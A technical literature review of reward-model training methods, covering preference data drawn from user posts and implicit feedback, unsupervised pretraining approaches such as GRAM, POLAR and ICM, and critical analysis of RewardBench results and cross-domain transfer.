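In one example, someone writes that a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak. A language model turns the post into a question a reader might ask, such as which method is best, and checks that the post contains enough information to answer it. The policy then writes several answers, and a judge model scores each one using the original post as a reference. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preferences without fitting a separate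 reward model.

The same policy writes both responses, and the post is never one of them, so training cannot reward human authorship. But other models make most of the decisions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rates the posts for quality, and only those with at least 4 points out of 5 are kept. The model that the policy starts from writes the questions and rejects unsuitable ones. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to use reference answers, picks the better response. The person who wrote the post supplied an opinion or some information but did not compare the two responses.

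Tan and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The win rates below are corrected for length. The usual DPO pipeline in the second row takes its prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and uses the same judge with no reference.

| Training of Mistral-7B-Instruct | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% |
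| Usual DPO pipeline | 26.6% |
| PUGC with DPO | 35.9% |
| PUGC without the post as a reference | 31.1% |
| PUGC with a random post as the reference | 16.7% |
| PUGC with a Skywork reward model as the judge | 16.1% |

PUGC beat the usual pipeline by 9.4 points. Without the reference post it would still have led by 4.6 points, so about half of the gain came from something else, probably the questions generated from the posts. A relevant reference post helped, but an irrelevant one removed all of the benefit. The choice of judge mattered even more. The Skywork model, which was not trained with reference answers, left the policy slightly worse than before, even though it had the right posts.

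Filtering posts by quality rating made much less difference. With 25,600 training examples, the win rate was 32.2% using posts rated 4 or 5, 30.6% using posts rated 2 or 3, and 31.3% with no filter. When the policy started from a less developed version of Mistral, PUGC's advantage over the usual pipeline was only 2 points. PUGC did not improve mathematics or coding, and the trained policy did worse than the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable posts and to a judge that was not trained to check reasoning.

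A post also gives one person's view. Whoever wrote the steak post prefers a pan to a grill, so PUGC treats an answer that agrees as better, whether or not most cooks would agree. People who write posts are not a random sample of those who read them.

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use many posts from one community instead of a single reference. For a new prompt, they find similar past discussions and convert the replies that the community accepted into vectors that represent their meaning. A new reply scores highly if its vector is close to many of these. They then train the policy on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. As with log-likelihood, the score measures how typical a reply is, so an unusual but excellent reply may score poorly.

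Gerard and Volkova's method deliberately learns what each community prefers. A question about weight loss, for example, calls for one kind of reply on a medical forum and another in a peer-support group. But they warn that members don't necessarily endorse everything that stays online, because moderators decide what stays and the most active members have the most influence. This risk is serious in some of the communities where they applied the method, including support groups for people with eating disorders, where a commonly accepted reply could still be harmful.

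### Clicks, copies and mouse movements

Chatbot developers can also observe what users do with an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying a response. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but not copying is weak evidence that they disliked it, because people often copy useful facts or code and rarely copy casual replies, even ones they enjoyed.

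The researchers therefore treat copying as dependent on both whether the user likes the answer and whether they are inclined to act. Suppose users like 60% of answers to both factual questions and casual messages. If they copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the casual ones, the copy rates are 30% and 3%. A reward model trained with every uncopied answer labelled as bad would rate the factual answers as ten times better.

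Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate whether the user liked the answer (y) and another to estimate whether the user was inclined to act (t). The probability that a user liked an answer without copying it is then

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

This probability is 43% (0.3/0.7) for the factual answers and 59% (0.57/0.97) for the casual ones. Training uses these probabilities instead of a firm "bad" label.

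Copying reveals only the product of y and t. A 30% copy rate could come from users who like 60% of answers and copy half of those, or from users who like 30% and copy them all. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the copy data alone do not guarantee correct estimates.

The ImplicitRM experiments used simulated copying data, made by taking three datasets with preference labels and simulating which good answers users would act on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ImplicitRM's scores accounted for 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% when every answer without feedback counted as bad. The default backbone was already a reward model, but the method also helped with ordinary Qwen3 backbones. Real users could behave less regularly than the simulated ones, for example by copying a bad answer to complain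 about it.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read chatbot answers. In 695 comparisons between two answers, reward models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. A model that also used the recordings reached 64%. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze overall, partly because people have to scroll through long answers.

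The 64% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers used all of the data to choose the 50 most useful measurements before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test answers had already influenced the model. The model needed the workers' stated preferences to learn what their movements meant. Chang and colleagues note that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A developer could use behaviour to extend a small set of such labels to many more conversations, but would still have to collect the first set.

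## Unsupervised training as a first stage before labelled data

Pre-training on forum votes helped most when labelled preferences were scarce. Text that nobody has voted on might help in the same way. A model could first learn from this text to compare responses, then learn from the labels which differences people care about. Experiments with three methods mostly support this idea, but the first stage usually adds only a few points. Only one of the methods trains on web pages as people wrote them, while the other two rely on answers or continuations written by language models.

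### Web text followed by curated preferences

In the second version of their paper, Fan and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter Llama models for one pass over RLHFMix1, a curated mixture of preference data. One started from the base model, one from the checkpoint trained on 11 million tokens of web text, and one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table shows their final gains on RewardBench 2 in percentage points.

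| Starting model | Math | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Web-trained | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

The paper never states explicitly what these gains are measured from, so it is unclear how much the web stage helped. The wording suggests that each gain is the model's final score minus its own score before the curated training. The best web-trained checkpoint scored 36.2%, a gain of 7.7 points, so the untrained model scored about 28.5%. If each model is compared with its own starting point, the base model ended near 35% and the web-trained model near 47%, an advantage of almost 12 points. If all the gains are measured from the untrained model, the web-trained model ended near 39%, about 4 points ahead of the base model, and the curated data added less than 3 points to its score after the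 web stage.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with instruction tuning. Fan and colleagues conclude that the web stage recovers much of the benefit of starting from an instruction-tuned model, and its gain is about 60% of the way from the smaller of the other two gains to the larger. But the table does not give starting scores, and a model that starts higher can gain less and still finish ahead.

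The web-trained model's overall gain was 3.9 points larger than the base model's, and Safety accounts for 2.7 of those points. It gained 16.3 points more than the base model on Safety, or about 73 questions, and the overall score weights six domains equally. On Math, the subject of the web text, it gained only 1.7 points more, or about three questions. This pattern is odd for a first stage that taught mathematics. Perhaps the base model had not finished learning from the safety examples after one pass, while a model with a working reward head could learn from them sooner. Training the base model for longer on the curated data would test this.

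The web-trained model gained little in the other domains, and Fan and colleagues suspect forgetting. In their training curves, scores fell when the data changed from web text to curated preferences. Safety scores also fell, but then rose well past their starting level. Mixing some web pairs into the labelled stage would show whether forgetting was the cause and might also prevent it.

The experiment does not test web training on the instruction-tuned model followed by labelled preferences. Developers would most want to know about this combination because they usually start from an instruction-tuned model, so a web stage is useful to them only if it adds something to that. The labelled stage was also weak by current standards. Skywork's labelled reward model of the same size and family scores 74.7% on RewardBench 2, far above any plausible final score for the base or web-trained model here.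 Any advantage from web training that appears after a little labelled training could disappear with much more.

### Learning to write answers before judging them

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled pairs of answers instead of web pages. Its generative reward model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" to indicate the better one, rather than using a head that outputs a score. To score a single response, the model compares it with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the response is better.

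The first stage trains the model to write both responses, one after the other, from the prompt x alone:

L_pre = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

This needs no information about which response is better. The second term trains the model to predict one response given the other. The researchers expect this to teach the model how responses to the same prompt relate. Removing this term lowered the RewardBench score by 1.9 points.

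The second stage trains the model to predict preference labels. It uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the labelled answer to 0.9 instead of 1. When A is the better response, and z_A and z_B are the model's raw outputs for the two tokens, the loss is

L = −log σ(z_A − z_B) + 0.1 · (z_A − z_B)

The smoothed loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the score gap. It is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, so smoothing discourages overconfidence much as score centering does in the web-text method.

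Wang, Gan and colleagues took 400,000 response pairs from Unified-Feedback, a labelled preference dataset, and hid the labels during the first stage. The pairs are answers to the kinds of prompts that reward models normally judge, so this stage is much closer to the final task than training on web pages is.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backbone, GRAM scored 85.1% on the first version of RewardBench. An ordinary reward model with a head, trained on the same preferences, scored 74.1%, and a generative one without GRAM's additions scored 80.0%. More than half of the 11-point lead over the ordinary model therefore came from the generative format. Removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, and label smoothing probably explains most of the rest of the lead. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the smoothing lowered the score from 83.6% to 82.1%.

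The researchers also tried the first stage alone and describe the results as comparable to those of the full method. However, the backbone was already instruction-tuned and could compare two answers when asked, so the test does not show how much of the performance came from that ability and how much from training on the unlabelled pairs. It therefore does not establish that labels are unnecessary.

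A test on summaries shows how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. All four models below trained on 5,000 labelled summary comparisons each, and three of them first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs each.

| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General responses, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6% |
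| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Training on general responses without summaries produced a gain of 10.9 points, compared with 18.2 for the best choice of data. Much of the benefit carried over from other tasks, but data closer to the target task helped more. Mathematical web pages are less like a chatbot's answers than any of these sets, so they may help less as a first stage.

The paper also reports that GRAM can adapt to a new task with far fewer labels. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled summary comparisons, it reached 75.6%, against 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. But GRAM had already learned from general preference labels in its second stage, so this result does not show that 3,000 labels are enough to build a reward model from unlabelled data.

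The policy trained with GRAM also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, at 11.1%, compared with 5.8% for a policy trained with the plain generative reward model and 3.1% for one with no reward training.

The successor model in *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) also writes an explanation before giving its verdict, but its training starts with labelled data. About 40,500 examples with written explanations train one model to justify a given preference. That model then writes explanations for a million pairs that already have preference labels, and the reward model learns from the result. The reward model then labels new data itself, in three rounds of 500,000 unlabelled examples each. It keeps a label only if repeated runs agree on it and it is confident enough.

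With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRAM-R² scored 10.1 points higher on RM-Bench than an ordinary reward model and 6.9 points higher than a plain generative one. These gains reflect the combined effects of the explanations and the extra data. The self-labelled examples extend a million existing labels and can inherit any systematic error in them, because repeated runs of one model can all make the same mistake.

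### Learning to recognise which model wrote an answer

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, which trains a reward model to tell whether two texts come from the same language model. They cut an opening of up to 1,024 tokens from a pretraining document and choose two language models at random. The first writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the second writes one, b. The reward model reads the opening x and a₁ as a reference, and must score a₂ above b:

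L = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

In Li and colleagues' caption experiments, telling authors apart was a harmful shortcut. POLAR makes this the goal, but the reference determines which author counts as correct. Ideally, a text's score depends on how much more likely the reference's author is to write it than another model is, so the same text can score high with one reference and low with another. If a weak model wrote the reference, the training rewards weak answers that resemble it.

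Dou and colleagues justify this with a standard result about policy training. If training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best possible policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ] + a constant for each prompt

A reward is therefore equivalent to a description of how the desired policy differs from the starting one. The researchers conclude that a model that can measure differences between policies can guide training toward any of them. The argument does not establish which policy is desirable, so people still have to specify that.

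In a second stage, the researchers train the reward model on 150,000 human-labelled examples. Each has a prompt and three answers that company staff ranked from best to worst. The best answer serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The reward model still needs a reference answer for every prompt when in use. For policy training, the researchers had GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 write references for 1.25 million prompts.

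The full dataset for the first stage has 3.6 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times as many as Fan and colleagues used. About 99% of it came from 131 base models, 78 of which were intermediate checkpoints of a single model, and the rest came from 53 chat models. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 H800 graphics processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, while the labelled stage took 16 processors about half an hour. The pre-training figure excludes the computation used to generate the text, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge is likely to be much greater than that needed to prepare ordinary pretraining data.

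The researchers ran an ablation to measure the effect of this first stage. They trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct as the policy with different reward models and averaged its scores over 20 benchmarks. Before training, the policy averaged 56.5.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labelled data and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
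| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training added 3.2 points with the smaller reward model, about half of its total improvement, and 2.4 points with the larger one, a little over a third. The reward models predicted human preferences about as well without pre-training, so the benefit appeared mainly in policy training. The first stage provides a real gain for developers who can run it, but the labels and references contributed much of the improvement.

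The references come from very strong models, so the policy might have improved just by copying them. Dou and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the same policy on the reference answers, which left its average at 56.4. Training with the reward model evidently made better use of the references than imitation did. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, POLAR raised the average from 47.4 to 56.3, while a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter WorldPM raised it to 49.6.

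POLAR's headline results on predicting human preferences are less representative. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.0% on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the strongest competing reward model. The paper reports a much smaller lead for the 1.8-billion-parameter version, which averaged 74.0% across all categories, against 72.4% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. POLAR also received the best-ranked answer as a reference and only had to choose between the other two, while the Skywork model saw no references.

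On the same test, the smaller POLAR model averaged 66.3% after the first stage alone, which uses no labels. An OpenAI embedding model that only measured how similar each answer was to the reference averaged 65.5%. After nearly a trillion tokens of training to recognise authorship, the POLAR model was therefore hardly better than an off-the-shelf similarity measure at predicting what people prefer. The 150,000 human rankings then raised its accuracy by almost 8 points.

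Even the finished model scores answers much higher when they resemble the reference in form. In an example from the paper, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as 3. An exact copy scores 0.69, and a reworded sentence with the same answer scores −1.34. A correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.48, while the wrong answers score about −9.3 or lower. The correct answers rank first, but the large penalty for showing correct work would push a policy trained on these scores toward the reference's style.

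Dou and colleagues also found that POLAR's validation loss falls predictably as the model grows, in proportion to N^(−0.0425) for N parameters, so a model ten times as large has about 9% lower loss. However, the loss measures how well the model distinguishes between policies, and the two POLAR models predicted human preferences about equally well despite their difference in size.

### Labelling answer pairs by mutual consistency

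GRAM and POLAR leave it to labelled data to define a good answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried instead to get the labels from a pretrained model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled pairs and a short description of the task, such as deciding which response is more helpful and harmless. It then searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

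U = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum of the log probabilities is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model has learned. For a set of four labels, the sum is −0.42 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three, and −2.04 if it gives each one 0.6. Labels contradict each other when, for example, A is labelled better than B and B is also labelled better than A.

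Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search builds the set gradually. It starts with about eight random labels, then picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the others. It then resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower U, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

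The search has to resolve contradictions directly because they have little weight in U. The researchers usually started with α = 50, so the difference between the two sums above changes U by 81 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only one or two. On pairs from Alpaca, a dataset of chatbot answers, the search without the consistency rule almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

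With the rule in place, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ICM's labels for Alpaca was more accurate than one trained on the dataset's human labels. One person labelled each pair in the human training data, while each test label was the majority view of four people. The comparison therefore shows only that ICM can beat noisy human labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training on ICM's labels gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels.

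ICM works only for ideas that the pretrained model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. A few human labels could reveal such a preference in a way that more unlabelled poems would not.

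*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats ICM and related methods as forms of regularisation, in which the pretrained model favours simple, coherent patterns of behaviour. It describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. In ICM, people also describe the task and choose the consistency rule. Wen and colleagues say people would still need to check whether the model has understood a principle as they intended.

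The researchers also tested the method on a larger scale with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM adapted for long texts to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a chat assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants' answers to RewardBench prompts, and their average scores were about the same. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The researchers attribute the lower scores to better human labels for those subjects. Because a reward model did the scoring, the result doesn't show that people would like the two assistants equally.

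## Whether the learned score holds outside its source domain

Fan and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on unlabelled text also works on questions unlike that text. They trained only on mathematical web pages and evaluated on RewardBench, whose questions also cover facts, safety and instructions. Scores rose most on Math, but they also rose elsewhere. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the peak gains on RewardBench 2 were 16.1 points on Math, 5.4 on Safety and 7.4 on the other domains. The final scores were still low.

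### Scores and starting points

The table shows each backbone's best score, in percent, and where that score ranks among the reward models that Fan and colleagues counted as similar in size. Random guessing scores 50% on the first version, according to *RewardBench*, and about 25% on the second.

| Backbone | RewardBench | Rank | RewardBench 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 60.0 | 3rd of 4 | 33.2 | 3rd of 4 |
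| Llama, 3 billion | 65.6 | 4th of 9 | 36.2 | 9th of 12 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, 3 billion | 70.0 | 3rd of 9 | 46.2 | 8th of 12 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 73.8 | 18th of 47 | 57.0 | 5th of 11 |

The two Llama models are the cleaner test because their backbones had not been instruction-tuned. Both finished well above chance on the original RewardBench and 8 to 11 points above chance on RewardBench 2. Skywork models of the same sizes and family, trained on labelled data, score 64.4% and 74.7% on RewardBench 2. Web training raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from about 28.5% to 36.2%, about a sixth of the way to the 74.7% of its Skywork counterpart.

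The gap between the web-trained model and the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model is probably widest on Safety. Malik and colleagues list the Skywork model at 69.4% on Math and 93.1% on Safety. If the web-trained model started near 25% in both domains, its peak gains would take it to about 41% on Math and 30% on Safety.

Skywork's lead does not show that training on labels always works better than training on web text, because Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models on 26 million curated pairs, while the web-trained models saw only 11 million tokens. Fan and colleagues' later experiment with curated preferences is a closer comparison because it used the same base backbone. One pass over the curated mixture raised the RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points, against 7.7 for web text. The web gain was measured at the peak score and the curated gain at the final score, so the difference does not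 prove that web text is better. But the results suggest that a small web-trained model can match a weak labelled one, and that Skywork's advantage depends on a large amount of carefully checked data.

The random head also affects the starting score. Fan and colleagues tried five untrained heads on this backbone, which averaged about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. If this is the usual interval for an average, individual heads had a standard deviation of about 3 points. A sixth random head would then have a 95% chance of scoring between about 17% and 35%, and the trained model's 36.2% is only just above that range. The trained model's own starting score is a better baseline, since that is the model that training changed. But a head that started low in one domain by chance could gain there just by moving back toward the average.

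The Math gain is large enough to be credible despite these doubts. It is 16.1 points, or about 29 of 183 questions, and a score between 30% and 40% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The Safety gain is about 24 of 450 questions, or two and a half standard errors, before allowing for the selection of the best checkpoint. Safety also rose by 4.4 points in the run on the other mathematical corpus, which makes a fluke of one dataset less likely. However, both runs probably began from the same random head, so their starting score may have been unusually low.

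### What the ranks mean

Fan and colleagues emphasise that all four models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2, but a top-ten rank is guaranteed in a size group of only four models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model came ninth of twelve, and two of the three models below it scored close to guessing.

The groups are also uneven in model size. The "3–4B" list for RewardBench 2 includes models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and several of these smaller models beat both web-trained ones. If the list included only 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, the web-trained Qwen and Llama models would rank fourth and fifth of six. The list for the largest Qwen model is too narrow, because it contains only 7-billion-parameter models. Models with 8 billion parameters are close enough in size to include, and Malik and colleagues list at least five reward models of that size that score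 above 72%, compared with 57.0% for the web-trained Qwen model.

The lists for the first version of the benchmark leave out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Liu and colleagues report scores of 85.2% to 93.4% for the four that would qualify by size. Adding them would move the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from third of four to fifth of six, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models from third and fourth of nine to fifth and sixth of eleven. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the eighteenth place out of 47 is less impressive than it looks, because 12 of the 29 models below it are versions or checkpoints of the same Tulu 2 reward model.

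The ranks do support the more modest conclusion that a web-trained model can beat labelled models whose training data was narrow or did not suit the benchmark. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's human preference data scores 48.4% on the first version and 25.0% on the second, no better than guessing on either. Another labelled model, with 7 billion parameters, scores 16.1% on the second version, well below guessing. But a web-trained model still scores far below the best labelled models of any size on the list. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 61.3% on RewardBench 2, higher than a web-trained model more than ten times its size.

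### How much the Qwen models already knew

The largest Qwen model has the most impressive score in the table, 57.0%, but it is hard to say how much of that came from training on web text. Fan and colleagues note that both instruction-tuned backbones started higher than the base models. Neither their paper nor their project page gives the starting scores.

The paper's abstract gives 7.7 points as the largest overall gain on RewardBench 2 "across models". If that covers all four backbones, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model must have scored at least 49.3% before training on web pairs, and the 3-billion-parameter one at least 38.5%. The larger model finished 32 points above guessing, and at least 24 of those points would then predate the training.

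A score of 49% is surprisingly high for a random head, but the benchmark's design makes it possible. The three wrong answers to a question often share a fault, such as ignoring the same instruction. If the backbone represents that fault clearly, it separates the right answer from the other three, and a random head will tend to rank the right answer either first or last. Accuracy on such questions could then average up to 50% across many heads, with some heads near 100% and others near 0%. An instruction-tuned backbone may represent these differences more clearly than a base model does. This is only a possible explanation, but testing several random heads on each Qwen backbone would be an easy way to check it.

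The Qwen backbone had already been through preference training. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen's developers used a reward model to guide the series' reinforcement learning stage. The final layer that produces the reward score is new, but its input comes from a network already trained toward answers that the developers' reward model scored highly. Although Fan and colleagues added no preference labels of their own, their finished reward model may still depend on labels used to train Qwen.

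### Why Safety scores rose after training on mathematics

A page about the height of a room contains nothing about harmful requests, but the design of the Safety questions may explain the Safety gain. Malik and colleagues built each question from one response that refuses and three that comply, and the refusal is the correct choice. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would get every question right, even if it also favoured refusing harmless requests.

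Fan and colleagues designed their training to teach coherence, meaning whether a text follows logically from its prompt. This may well help with Math, where a wrong step breaks the argument. It is less clear why it would help with Safety, because when a user asks how to pick a lock, instructions can be as coherent a reply as a refusal.

Favouring answers that are relevant to the prompt should lower a model's score. A detailed answer to a harmful question contains many words specific to that question, while "I can't help with that" could follow almost any harmful request. A model that had learned only relevance would tend to rank the compliant answers first and score below 25%. Some refusals do restate the request or explain what is wrong with it, which would weaken the effect.

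Response length is a simpler explanation, because refusals are often shorter than the answers they replace. Any shift toward shorter responses would therefore raise the Safety score, even if the model learned nothing about harm. Training on continuations of equal length does not rule this out, and Fan and colleagues did not report how their scores varied with length.

The follow-up experiments on images show how large this effect can be. Li and colleagues used the same recipe to train heads on altered captions with four sizes of backbone, then tested them on the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench. Accuracy was 99.8% with the 2-billion-parameter backbone, 95.1% with 4 billion, 18.7% with 8 billion and 74.2% with 32 billion. The ability to recognise unsafe answers is unlikely to disappear between 4 and 8 billion parameters and then mostly return at 32 billion.

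Li and colleagues conclude that the category measures length for these heads, because the 2-billion-parameter head scored shorter answers higher and the 8-billion-parameter head scored longer ones higher. Chance does not explain the difference, since in eight repeated runs of a simpler version of the experiment, the smaller backbone averaged 96.7% and the larger 56.9%, and the runs for each differed by only about a point.

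Including this one category reverses the ranking of the two heads. On the five categories that Li and colleagues consider trainable, the 8-billion-parameter head scored 65.8% and the 2-billion-parameter head 60.2%. On the whole benchmark, the smaller head was ahead, by 70.8% to 65.9%.

The result shows that a safety score can rise or fall dramatically for a reason unrelated to safety. It does not prove that length caused the Safety gain on text, because the models, training and benchmark were all different. Fan and colleagues also report steady gains on every category of the first RewardBench, which counts against the simplest version of the length explanation. That benchmark's safety questions include requests that a model should answer, and a general preference for short refusals would lower the score on those requests. The category average could still rise if the model gained more on the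 requests it should refuse than it lost on the others, so separate scores for the two groups would be more informative.

The remaining possibility is that the backbone already represented the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and reward training happened to connect the score to it. Base models are trained on many refusals, warnings and moderators' decisions. The random-head control shows that an untrained head does not reliably use this information. It cannot show what training added, because a head could make the same gain on Safety by learning about coherence, length or refusals. Fan and colleagues' experiments did not separate these explanations. Matching the lengths of the four answers to each question would test whether length explains the gain, and adding harmless requests with needless refusals would test whether refusals do.

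### Values that come with the backbone

Other research supports the idea that much of a reward model's behaviour comes from its backbone. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

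Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate, and the two families still had much in common. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included 5 about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama models included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

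The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured it by comparing the probability p that a Gemma model gives a word with the probability q that a Llama model gives it:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Without multiplying by the average probability, meaningless tokens would dominate the comparison. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. Multiplying by the average probability reduces that to almost nothing, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings tested of Llama and Gemma models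 with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference labels remove the difference by training reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. With 77,000 labelled pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 pairs, the Llama and Gemma models became similar on these two groups of words, but a Qwen model still differed from both. Two existing reward models still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method meant to preserve the backbone's language abilities, which may also preserve its values.

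Web-trained reward models probably keep more of these tendencies. Fan and colleagues made a few hundred updates using about 7,000 passages of mathematics, which are unlikely to change much about how a model ranks freedom and love. If so, their Llama and Qwen models should differ on questions about values even though they trained on the same kind of pages. This would be easy to check with the same word lists.

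The study measured preferences between single words, not changes in benchmark scores, so it does not explain the Safety gain. But it shows that a reward model's score reflects judgements that the model did not learn from its training data, even when people labelled that data carefully. Good results outside mathematics are therefore weak evidence that the model learned the relevant skills from mathematical text.

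### From image captions to other visual tasks

In a second test of transfer, Li and colleagues trained heads only to score a caption above an altered copy, then evaluated them on Multimodal RewardBench, which also covers knowledge, mathematics and code. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly in six of the benchmark's categories. The untrained column uses the backbone's log-likelihood as the score.

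| Category | Untrained, 4 billion | Trained head, 4 billion | Trained head, 32 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 44.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| General preference | 55.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 58.1 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 67.6 |
| Coding | 36.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Simple questions about an image | 89.2 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 87.2 |

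The most striking result is in mathematics, because captions contain hardly any. The 4-billion-parameter head scored 13.4 points above the untrained backbone on mathematics and 4 points above GPT-4o. The heads scored below GPT-4o on knowledge, code and general preference. This pattern is plausible because training on altered colours, numbers and positions should help a model notice errors of detail more than it helps the model judge which of two sound answers people would prefer.

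These gains are not directly comparable with Fan and colleagues', which were measured against a random head. The baseline here scores with the model's word probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from using an intermediate layer instead. Comparing against a random head on the same layer would show how much the captions contributed.

VL-RewardBench is a better test of transfer because it was not used to choose the layer and shared no images or prompts with the training captions. The 32-billion-parameter head scored 72.4%, against a published 65.8% for GPT-4o. The difference is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model and no longer a demanding standard. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the backbone averaged 64.6% when asked to write a verdict and 59.9% when the trained head scored its internal state. However, the head takes much less compute to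 run because it needs only one pass through the model for each answer.

The overall score on VL-RewardBench depends heavily on how well a model spots hallucinations, which 749 of the 1,247 pairs test. The 32-billion-parameter head scored 81.0% on those pairs, 66.3% on the 317 that test reasoning and 47.5% on the 181 general questions. Weighting the three groups equally would lower its overall score from 72.4% to 64.9%.

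On the general questions, the largest head did no better than guessing, and the smaller ones did worse, at 42.0% to 42.5%. All three scored below their own untrained backbones, which ranged from 45.9% to 52.5%. Training on captions had made the heads better at detecting hallucinations but worse at judging ordinary answers.

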